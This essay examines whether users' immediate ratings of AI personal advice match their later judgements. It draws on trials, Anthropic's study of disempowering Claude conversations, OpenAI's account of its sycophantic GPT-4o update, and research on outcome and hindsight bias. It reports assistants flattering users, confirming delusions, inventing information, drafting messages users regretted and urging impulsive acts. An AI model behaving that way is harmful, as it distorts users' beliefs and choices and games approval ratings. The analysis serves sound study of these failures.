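Each $x_j$ is how far one of the person's ratings is above or below the average, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that rating predicts following the advice when the other ratings stay the same. The model also included scores for the AI's sycophancy and for how actively the person took part in the conversation.

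Intention to follow the advice was by far the best predictor of whether people followed it, with a coefficient of 0.66. Each extra point of intention multiplies the odds by about 1.9, which would raise a 75% chance to 85%. Surprise came second, at 0.13, so an extra point would raise the same 75% chance to 77%. The effect of surprise is weak evidence against the idea that people were only reporting things they already planned to do, because those suggestions should not have surprised them.

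Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not clearly predict whether people followed it. The ratings may still be useful, because people who think advice is valuable will usually intend to follow it, and a statistical model that already includes intention may gain little from adding the other ratings.

Overall sycophancy also did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis that split sycophancy into parts, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery or more attempts to win their approval. The researchers caution that users influence what the AI says, so people who attract flattery may also be more likely to follow advice.

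These results are less useful to developers than they might appear. Asking users whether they intend to follow advice would help predict whether they will, but training an assistant to maximise that intention would make it more persuasive whether or not its advice was good. It would be more useful to know which first-session ratings predicted that the advice made people feel better, but the published analysis doesn't cover that.

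### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

One conversation might be too little to do lasting good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which people talked to an AI in 20 sessions over a month. The researchers varied how strongly the AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, using *steering vectors*, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one tendency in its behaviour. They also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional issues or politics, and whether the AI was personalised.

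Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood around the time of a conversation but, as in the UK trial, this did not lead to better well-being some weeks later. The researchers measured well-being before and after the month with standard questionnaires on social connection, depression and anxiety, loneliness and general well-being.

People who spent the month discussing emotional issues ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.11. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the emotional issues group would have a worse score than a randomly chosen person from the politics group about 52% of the time.

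A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect, so the researchers think it built up with repeated use. That conclusion is less certain because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Someone who has spent a month describing their worries may also report more of them on a questionnaire without having become unhappier.

*Tailored to you*, which summarises the trial, reports that relationship-seeking behaviour also had some effect on how attached people became to the AI. Personalisation made people more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but it didn't make the AI more appealing or improve their emotional or social health. In the UK trial, by contrast, personal information had a small benefit. GPT-4o had answers to a questionnaire about the person's problem in that trial, whereas the AI in this one had people's earlier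 chats, which may be less useful for giving advice.

*Tailored to you* also reports its own trial, in which 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The researchers at Google DeepMind compared an AI that remembered earlier sessions, one that had the results of a long personal questionnaire and one that had neither. People's ratings of the AI's usefulness and competence changed over the week, and the changes depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

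This makes a rating gap hard to measure. Suppose a user rates some advice on Monday, talks to the assistant every day and rates Monday's advice again on Friday. Their view of the assistant may have changed over the week for reasons unrelated to how the advice turned out. Researchers can allow for this by comparing people who have learned the outcome with people who have used the assistant equally often but haven't. Daily ratings can't replace a second rating of the same advice, because each one covers a new conversation. Even the trial's question about regret was about whether people wished they had disclosed less to the AI, not whether they wished they had ignored its advice.

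### An app designed to improve well-being

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a six-week trial with 486 students of Flourish, a purpose-built mental health app. Some students got the app at once, and the rest went on a waiting list. Those with the app did better than those on the waiting list on positive emotions, loneliness and sense of belonging.

The benefits were small. The standardised coefficients, which measure how the two groups' scores diverged over time, were −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Both barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.038 and *p* = 0.030), and a third, for closeness to the university, narrowly missed it (*p* = 0.070). When researchers test many outcomes, a few are likely to pass by chance.

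The analysis included every student who was offered the app, even those who hardly opened it. This is the fairest way to measure the effect of offering the app, because it keeps the two groups comparable. But it probably understates the effect on students who used the app regularly.

The result is compatible with the UK trial's because the comparison groups were so different. Students on the waiting list knew they were receiving nothing, so some of the app users' advantage may have come from the attention or from expecting the app to work. With a waiting list, the UK trial might also have shown a benefit, and the benefit of Flourish might have disappeared if the other students had discussed their hobbies with a chatbot. Six weeks with an app designed to support well-being is also a larger intervention than 20 minutes with a general assistant.

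Some of the students' positive feelings faded over the six weeks, and part of the app's benefit appeared to be that they faded less. This kind of benefit is almost impossible for a user to notice. A student who feels worse in week six than in week one might reasonably conclude that the app did nothing and later give it a low rating, even though she would have felt worse still without it. Only a comparison with students who didn't have the app can show the benefit.

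Users can miss harms for the same reason. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others (a standardised effect of −0.10), and the difference was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16). They also spent more time with other people. Some explained that they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

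Most of these participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the study is not about personal advice. But it shows a downside that ratings of individual answers would miss. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague to fix a spreadsheet will rate the answer by whether the spreadsheet works. They are unlikely to lower the rating, either that day or a month later, because they missed a conversation with the colleague.

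### Surveys of people who acted on AI advice

Surveys can reach far more people than trials and can cover advice that people sought for their own reasons. The price comparison company Uswitch reports in *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) that 23% of AI users in the UK say incorrect chatbot advice has caused them a real problem, such as lost money, a health scare or a damaged relationship.

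This figure is weak evidence about how advice usually turns out. Uswitch published it in a press release, and a company looking for coverage has an incentive to ask about alarming things. Respondents judged for themselves whether the advice was wrong and whether it caused the problem. The release doesn't compare the harm with how often advice turned out well, and nobody recorded what respondents thought of the advice when they received it.

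The figure also counts people, not pieces of advice. If one answer in 1,000 caused a problem, about 23% of people who had asked 260 questions would have had at least one problem. The same survey result could therefore come from an assistant that is nearly always harmless or from one that often gives bad advice to people who rarely use it.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, a smaller academic study, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked people to look back at their own chat histories. They analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people for cases where someone treated the AI as an authority on a subjective personal question, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship was right for them. Participants were often unaware that they did this, and said they were dissatisfied with it once they saw the analysis.

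These people averaged about 2,700 prompts each, so they were probably heavier users than most. They were also judging a habit rather than the results of any particular advice. Someone could be pleased with every answer about their relationship, and with what happened after each one, but still be unhappy to discover that they had asked an AI about it 40 times.

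## Ratings and regret among users of deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have the conversations and any ratings users gave, so they can study advice without relying on anyone's memory of it. Sharma and colleagues did this with Claude. Some users clearly approved of harmful conversations at first and regretted them later, but the researchers never compared two ratings by the same person, and much of the difference between the early and late ratings could come from how they sorted the conversations. News reports have summarised the results as showing that users in general approve first and regret later.

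### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

In the study's terms, an assistant disempowers someone when it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them to put economic needs first when they care more about the environment. Or it might distort their action if they know the facts and want to save the forest but are short of time, so they submit a comment it drafted that misstates their position.

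Taking advice isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who follows a doctor's recommendation defers to an authority, but the result may be exactly what they want.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as debugging, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A mild case might be a user asking whether to send an email now or in the morning. Where Opus 4.5 found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary.

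| What the assistant may distort | Typical severe case | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actualised distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

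These conversations are rare overall but much more common when people want personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Users had usually asked for the kind of response they received. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing too readily with something they already suspected, and less often by making things up outright. When users relied on Claude to act for them, it most often wrote complete messages for them to send, typically to partners or relatives, and many users accepted these with a word like "perfect".

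The ratings of potential are reasonably reliable. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for the three distortions and four risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus 4.5 matched these labels exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

The researchers had much less data for checking the labels for actualised distortion. They adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of real examples for beliefs and actions, but they found no examples for value judgements. The December sample contained about 270 conversations with signs of actualised distortion of actions, out of 13,172 with moderate or severe potential for it. If Opus 4.5 wrongly labelled just 1% of those 13,172 conversations as showing such signs, those errors would account for about half of the 270.

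### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could look further back when studying them. They classified 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, of which 79.8% had received a thumbs-up. The next table shows which groups had a higher or lower rate.

| What the assistant may have distorted | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs of actualised distortion |
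|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above | Above |
| Value judgements | Above | Below |
| Actions | Above | Below |

Ratings in the first column were not lower for conversations with disempowerment potential, as they should have been if users had noticed it and disliked it. A developer watching the thumbs-up rate would therefore get no warning. The same pattern appeared in every topic area, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

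Timing could also explain the higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential, so they don't show that users prefer disempowering replies. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Conversations with this potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated all conversations more highly, but the researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period.

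Timing could slightly raise the thumbs-up rate for conversations with disempowerment potential. The average rate across all conversations was 77.8% through May 2025 and 82.9% afterwards. If conversations with disempowerment potential were twice as common in the later period, and users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month, their overall thumbs-up rate would be about 80.7%. That is almost a point above the baseline, only because more of them came from the period with higher ratings.

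The classification itself may matter more, because the groups with moderate or severe potential are likely to contain few of the people who would have pressed thumbs-down, whatever users in general think of such replies. Under the instructions for value judgements, frequent disagreement from the user counts towards a lower level, so a conversation may be classified as "mild" if the user argues with Claude's moral verdicts and "moderate" if they accept them. For actions, a conversation typically needs at least three requests for direction to count as moderate, and a user who dislikes being told what to do will probably object or leave before then.

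Users in distress may also rate conversations differently, since someone with nobody else to talk to might be grateful for almost any patient reply. Disempowerment potential was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, such as a recent breakup or a mental health crisis.

Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, so they can't separate these explanations. Their test of a preference model did compare replies to the same message, and they found no strong preference for the disempowering ones.

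### Whether the same users changed their minds

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the people affected "initially rate these conversations positively", but that the pattern reversed when they had apparently acted on what Claude told them. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that users tend to rate disempowering conversations poorly "later". Both descriptions suggest that the same people gave a high rating and then a low one.

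Each conversation had only one rating, and the researchers didn't track users from one conversation to the next. Suppose the woman in the invented example pressed thumbs-up on the draft message, and a different user pressed thumbs-down after regretting a message he had sent. Her rating would raise the rate in the first column and his would lower the rate in the second, although neither had changed their mind. If she came back and pressed thumbs-down, the analysis would not connect her two ratings.

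The low ratings for actions also follow partly from the definition. Opus 4.5 counted an action as distorted only if the user had acted because of Claude's influence and either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action hadn't reflected their own judgement or values. If the ex-partner had answered warmly and the woman had come back to thank Claude, her conversation would not have counted. Users who tell an assistant "you made me do stupid things" seldom press thumbs-up, so a low rate of positive ratings in this group was almost certain in advance.

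According to Anthropic's summary, users rate these conversations poorly "when they appear to have taken actions based on the outputs". That wording leaves out the users' regret and makes it sound as if people who act on Claude's advice are generally dissatisfied with it. The study includes no figure for all users who acted on the advice.

This group also differs from the set of users for whom the advice turned out badly. The instructions exclude users who weighed Claude's suggestion, made a deliberate choice and had a poor result, as well as those who followed technical advice that failed. But they include people who regret relying on Claude at all, for example because they keep asking it to make decisions after resolving to stop. These people might have no complaint about any particular piece of advice.

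For beliefs, the definition covers users who regret a false belief and users who embrace one, for instance by thanking Claude for revealing a conspiracy that doesn't exist. Most of the users in the December sample who showed signs of distorted beliefs still held them. Since gratitude can qualify a conversation for this group, its high ratings are unsurprising, as are the low ratings for regretted actions.

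Some of these users had also acted on their conversations by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or cancelling subscriptions, and some had lost money or become isolated. So people don't necessarily regret a conversation after acting on it, even when the results are bad.

They may also have had no way to discover the mistake. Claude was most likely to distort beliefs about what other people thought or felt, such as whether a colleague was secretly in love with the user. If Claude says the colleague is hiding his feelings, both coldness and friendliness from him would fit that explanation.

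The finding about value judgements rests on very little evidence. The December sample of 1.5 million conversations contained no actualised cases, so it is fairly certain that the true rate that week was below about two in a million. At their peak in August 2025, signs of actualised belief distortion were about 20 times as common among rated conversations as in the December sample. If the same multiple applied to value judgements throughout, the rated conversations would contain fewer than 25 cases. Those cases also had to include signs of regret, and the researchers could not check the classifier against a real example.

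Individual transcripts are better evidence that some people did change their minds. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and ex-partners. Many wrote that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". Some recipients had rejected or blocked them. Nobody recorded what these users first thought of the wording, but they must have thought well enough of it to send it, so they would probably have rated it higher then than they did afterwards.

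The word "instantly" also suggests that some of them, like the woman who reread her message the next morning, could tell before anyone replied that what they had sent didn't sound like them.

Even for these users, a thumbs-down is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues analysed each rated conversation only up to the message that the user rated, so any regret in the transcript came before the rating. If someone writes that a message Claude wrote has ended a friendship and gets a bland apology, the thumbs-down may be for the apology. The researchers treat the rating as applying to the whole conversation, which is reasonable on average but doesn't show what a particular user meant.

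### Who comes back to report

The study could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so it missed users who complained in a new chat or never returned.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a difficult message and 750 send it, about the same proportion as followed GPT-4o's personal advice in the UK trial. Of the 750, 150 regret sending it and 600 are pleased. People with a complaint may be more likely to return, so suppose 20% of those with regrets report back, compared with 5% of those who are pleased. That gives 30 reports from each group, so half of the reports are of regret, although only 20% of the people who sent the message regret it.

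The general rule is

$$\frac{\text{regretful reports}}{\text{pleased reports}} = \frac{\text{people with regrets}}{\text{people who are pleased}} \times \frac{\text{reporting rate with regrets}}{\text{reporting rate if pleased}}$$

Here the first fraction on the right is 150/600, or one quarter, and the second is 20/5, or four, so the two kinds of report are equally common. A developer can't recover the true share from the reports without also knowing how much more likely one group is to report than the other.

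The bias could also make regret look rarer than it is. People who blame Claude for a broken friendship might never want to use it again, while those with good news might enjoy sharing it. Swapping the two reporting rates would give about eight regretful reports and 120 pleased ones, so only 6% of reports would express regret.

Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actualised distortion are probably too low, because so many users never return. Regret could still be over-represented among the reports. In the first version of the example, the 30 regretful reports are far fewer than the 150 people with regrets, but they make up 50% of all reports, well above the true rate of 20%.

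Uneven reporting can even look like a change of mind. Suppose the 150 people never liked the draft but sent it because they couldn't think of anything better. If all 750 had rated it on receipt, 80% would have given it a thumbs-up. Only 50% of the 60 who report back would do so, a drop of 30 points even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Under the study's definition, the classifier would also discard the 30 pleased reports and keep the 30 regretful ones. Including everyone who reported acting would correct that exclusion, but not the difference in who reports.

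Some users are probably more likely than others to report back. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actualised distortion were more common when the user was emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These users may be easier to mislead, but someone who sees Claude as a partner or a mentor is also more likely to return and tell it how things went, so the same pattern could appear even if they were no more likely to regret anything.

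### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic examined its ratings after the fact, whereas OpenAI relied on its own ratings when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew. OpenAI explained what went wrong in a short public statement after the withdrawal and a more detailed one on 2 May 2025.

The update included a reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

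Besides complimenting users excessively, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This made it a poor source of advice for someone deciding late at night whether to text an ex-partner.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to make release decisions tracked sycophancy. The A/B test, which also looked good, measured thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers had doubts, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later described its decision to go ahead as "the wrong call".

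The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of judgement. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test, whether its answers have become more useful or just more flattering. The experts' impressions were vague, but the experts weren't being flattered about their own problems.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

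So user feedback probably helped cause the problem and then helped expose it, possibly because so many people were using the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If 2% of them strongly disliked the new personality, that would be 10 million people, and their complaints would be hard to miss. In a test with 10,000 users, the same 2% would be 200 people, and the approval of the rest could easily hide their dislike in the average.

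Users may also have tired of the flattery. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that feels encouraging in one conversation may seem hollow by the tenth, once the user has noticed that the assistant praises every idea. Users' opinion of the assistant could change in this way without their learning how any of its advice turned out.

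Neither account contains evidence of how the advice turned out. The update was available for only a few days, which is too short to see the results of most decisions about jobs or relationships. OpenAI reported no second ratings from people who had followed the updated model's suggestions. The users who complained may not have been those who pressed thumbs-up.

The episode also can't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. OpenAI described its own explanation as an early assessment. The case does show that immediate ratings can favour a version of an assistant that its developers, within days of releasing it, consider unfit for use.

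OpenAI responded mainly by reducing the influence of ratings on releases. It said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a model and comment on it before release. Unlike users who only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the volunteers could explain what they disliked, but they would still judge most advice before they knew how it turned out.

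OpenAI had also promised in its first statement to revise its feedback collection to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

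## Errors in judgements made after the outcome

People know more about advice once they have lived with the result, but they also tend to mistake bad luck for bad advice. Having acted on the advice can make them defend or resent it more than it deserves. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction makes sense if people judge advice better later despite these errors.

### Sound advice that fails

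Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to get her deposit back from a reluctant landlord. In cases like hers, a formal letter works 80% of the time and a friendly phone call 50%, for about the same effort. The assistant recommends the letter, which is the better advice given what anyone could know, but one in five tenants who follow it won't get their money. If it had recommended phoning, half the tenants would have got their deposits back and would probably have been pleased with the worse advice.

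A tenant who knows these figures has no reason to think less of the advice when her landlord refuses. Most users don't know them, so for them the outcome is some evidence of quality. If a tenant who doesn't know them starts out thinking the assistant was equally likely to recommend the 80% method or the 50% one, a refusal should lower her confidence that it recommended the better one from 50% to 29%, and a refund should raise it to 62%.

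Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that kind of inference. They use the term *outcome bias* only when someone already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and the outcome still changes their opinion of the decision.

### Outcome bias

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, well separated from the first, in which the man died.

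Across all the cases, students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. The researchers asked eight of them whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Another of the experiments used a gamble much like the tenant's letter. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although they could learn nothing about his judgement from the result.

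The bias also affected whom people would trust next time. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 for each red card. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But losing is a better reason than winning to abandon an unknown deck, so participants became less willing to trust the student who had chosen better. Companies that judge an assistant by whether users come back could likewise underrate one whose good advice turned out badly.

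Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a similar test. In that test, the operation that failed seems to have had the lower risk of death (2% instead of 8%), so people apparently rated the safer decision lower. The table gives the average ratings of the bypass decision, all on scales from −3 to 3.

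| Experiment and decision-maker | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1988, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| 2025, physician | 1.66 | 0.88 |

In the 2023 replication, participants rated the decision higher after success than after failure, by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, which are large effects. Most of the participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that outcomes should count, so many people don't consider it a mistake to judge a decision by its result. Only 44 people thought outcomes shouldn't count, and they too rated the decision higher after success (1.71 compared with 0.96 after failure).

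Users may not be equally biased about their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey did not test. Neither their experiment nor the replication included people who learned no outcome, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the original finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

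Knowing that advice was sound can keep a loss from lowering its rating without making the loss easier to bear. Bachmann (2018), in *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, had people make investment decisions with or without advice, then randomly gave them a gain, a loss or neither. Advice that removed doubt about which choice was best could eliminate outcome bias in people's ratings of the decision, especially after losses. But for a given rating of the decision, people who had received advice reacted more strongly to a loss than people who hadn't, and they were less willing to repeat the choice. A thumbs-down after a loss doesn't show whether the user thinks the advice was bad or only feels bad about the loss.

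### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended also tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) demonstrated this *hindsight bias* with short accounts of unfamiliar events. In one subexperiment, students in Israel read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending to each group as true, so three of the four reports were false.

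Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory a 57% chance, compared with 34% among students who had read no ending. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, people who had read an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending also changed which facts people thought mattered. For example, students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

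Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a related study, people estimated the probabilities of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Users who try to recall what they first thought of advice may make the same mistake, so a later recollection is a poor substitute for an immediate rating.

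On average, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If that applied to the tenant, she would think in hindsight that the letter had about a 33% chance of failing, rather than 20%. The letter would still seem a better choice than phoning, which had a 50% chance of failing. But if phoning had only a 25% chance of failing, the letter would look like a mistake that the assistant should have seen.

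The size of the bias in experiments like these is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. One of these, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that other studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

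### Why later ratings can be too high

Following advice is a decision, so calling the advice bad can mean admitting to a bad choice. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I am sensible" and "I did something foolish", *cognitive dissonance*. People can relieve it by changing one of the beliefs. The woman whose ex-partner blocked her might decide that the message was worth sending because at least she knows where she stands. She may not be able to tell whether this is a real insight or just a consolation.

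The experimental support for this is indirect. Baron and Hershey cite two dissonance experiments, by Sherman and by Pallak and colleagues, in which unforeseeable consequences changed how people felt about a task they had decided to do. Baron and Hershey suggest that people may hold themselves responsible for both good and bad luck, becoming smug after success or reproaching themselves after failure. So dissonance doesn't always lead people to defend their choices. Neither experiment involved AI advice.

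People in the UK trial who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice valued it more, and self-justification is one of several possible reasons. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had little to justify and could admit to a bad purchase without hurting their pride. People who have quit a job on an assistant's advice may be much slower to lower their rating.

False beliefs can also keep a later rating high, as they seem to have done for some Claude users who acted on a delusion and still approved of the conversation. More ordinary false beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant recommends a useless cold remedy, and nine in ten colds clear up within ten days anyway. Most of the people who take it and recover will probably credit the remedy. Even after seeing the result, they have no comparison to show them that they would have recovered without it.

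### Why later ratings can be too low

The evidence is mixed on whether people blame an adviser when things go wrong. Free Malaysia Today's *Why you should stop following other people’s bad advice* (2025) reports research in which people who followed bad advice against their own judgement blamed themselves more, but did not blame the adviser more. The explanation offered is that going against their own judgement makes people think more about the better choices they could have made. The research was on human advisers, but if it also holds for AI, a user who follows advice despite their doubts may deeply regret it without giving the assistant a lower rating.

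People choosing between an AI and a human expert sometimes shifted the blame for a choice they regretted. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), many participants explained their regret by saying they had overestimated the expert or the AI. Participants repeatedly blamed the expert in only one condition, in which they had chosen the expert although most people favoured the AI. Those who had picked the AI expressed regret more often than those who had picked the expert.

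Observers seem to hold an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed advice to behave selfishly. The score for responsibility shifted to the adviser was 37.8 when a human had written the advice and 35.7 when an AI had, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If users judge their own advisers in the same way, blame should lower later ratings of an AI no more than those of a person, and possibly slightly less.

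The bypass replication provides some evidence that people judge someone who decides for another person more harshly when the outcome is bad. Participants rated the physician's and the patient's decisions about equally after success, but rated the physician's lower after failure. They also held physicians less responsible after failures than after successes, so blame for the death doesn't seem to explain the lower rating.

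Aiyer and colleagues cite research, including work by Kahneman and Tversky, which found that people regret actions that end badly more than failures to act that end equally badly. The pattern doesn't hold in every experiment, but where it does, it would lower people's later ratings of advice to act. Suppose two men have long been out of touch with their sisters. One follows advice to write, and his sister tells him never to contact her again. The other follows advice not to write, and never hears from his sister. Both have lost contact for good, but the first is more likely to wish he had ignored the advice.

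An assistant trained on later ratings might therefore learn to recommend waiting. Missing information would add to this tendency, because people who wait often learn nothing that could make them lower their rating.

### Outcomes that users never see

Users rarely learn how the option they rejected would have gone. Even when someone else takes it, the result may depend on the person.

When people know how the rejected option would have turned out, they use that information to judge the choice. In Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment, some participants read that the man had taken the certain $200 instead of the gamble. They rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. This is also a bias, since he couldn't have known the gamble's result when he chose.

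Users who don't know what would have happened if they had acted differently have to imagine it. A tenant whose letter failed may think that a phone call would have worked, although it would have failed half the time. She will probably be even more convinced if she had wanted to phone and the assistant talked her out of it.

Errors in judgements made after the outcome are a particular problem for honest advice that people don't want to hear. Suppose 100 people ask about opening a restaurant, each with a 20% chance of success, and the assistant advises them all against it. They are disappointed and rate the advice low. Sixty of them follow it, keep their jobs and never find out whether they would have failed. Of the 40 who go ahead, eight succeed and conclude that the assistant was wrong. The other 32 fail, and only they see evidence that the assistant was right.

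Among the 60 who took the advice, low ratings may stay low for years, because these users gave up something they wanted and can see no benefit from it. The gap between their first and later ratings would be near zero, as it is for mediocre advice that users never rated highly.

### Whether later judgement has authority over one's own life

Despite these errors, a person's considered later judgement is probably the best one available about their own life. Only the woman in the invented example can say whether the message sounded like her. Someone who has spent a year in a new job knows what the days are like. No adviser could have told them that, and they couldn't have fully imagined it beforehand. An outsider would need a very good reason to overrule them on that.

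People can show hindsight bias and still learn from an outcome, so the bias doesn't defeat this claim. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes research by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated values and then learned the true ones. They misremembered their estimates as closer to the truth, but they also made better estimates for new items. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that she saw a breakup coming may still have become a better judge of her next relationship. This claim depends on whether people are better placed to judge after the outcome than before it, and they often are.

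People can change their minds about advice more than once, and it isn't obvious why their last opinion should count most. A judgement made calmly, with some effort to recall what was known at the time, deserves more weight than a first reaction, but it is still unclear how long to wait before asking people for that judgement.

A more serious objection is that following the advice can change the person who judges it. Suppose someone moves to a big city on an assistant's advice and comes to love crowds and late nights. If she had stayed in her village, she would have come to love the quiet. She would approve of the advice whichever life was better for her, so her approval can't show which one was. The problem is worse if the assistant helped change what she wants.

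Advice can also affect people other than the user. A user who took an assistant's advice and refused to apologise to a friend may be content a year later, while the friend, who deserved the apology, is not. The user's authority over their own life doesn't extend to judging how the advice affected the friend.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat users' later judgements as authoritative on whether they are glad of what happened, but much less so on whether the advice was sound or its factual claims were true. For a bedtime routine or a weekly schedule, what matters most is whether the user is glad of the result. Users can also try such things repeatedly and go back if they don't like them, so luck and imagined alternatives affect their judgements less.

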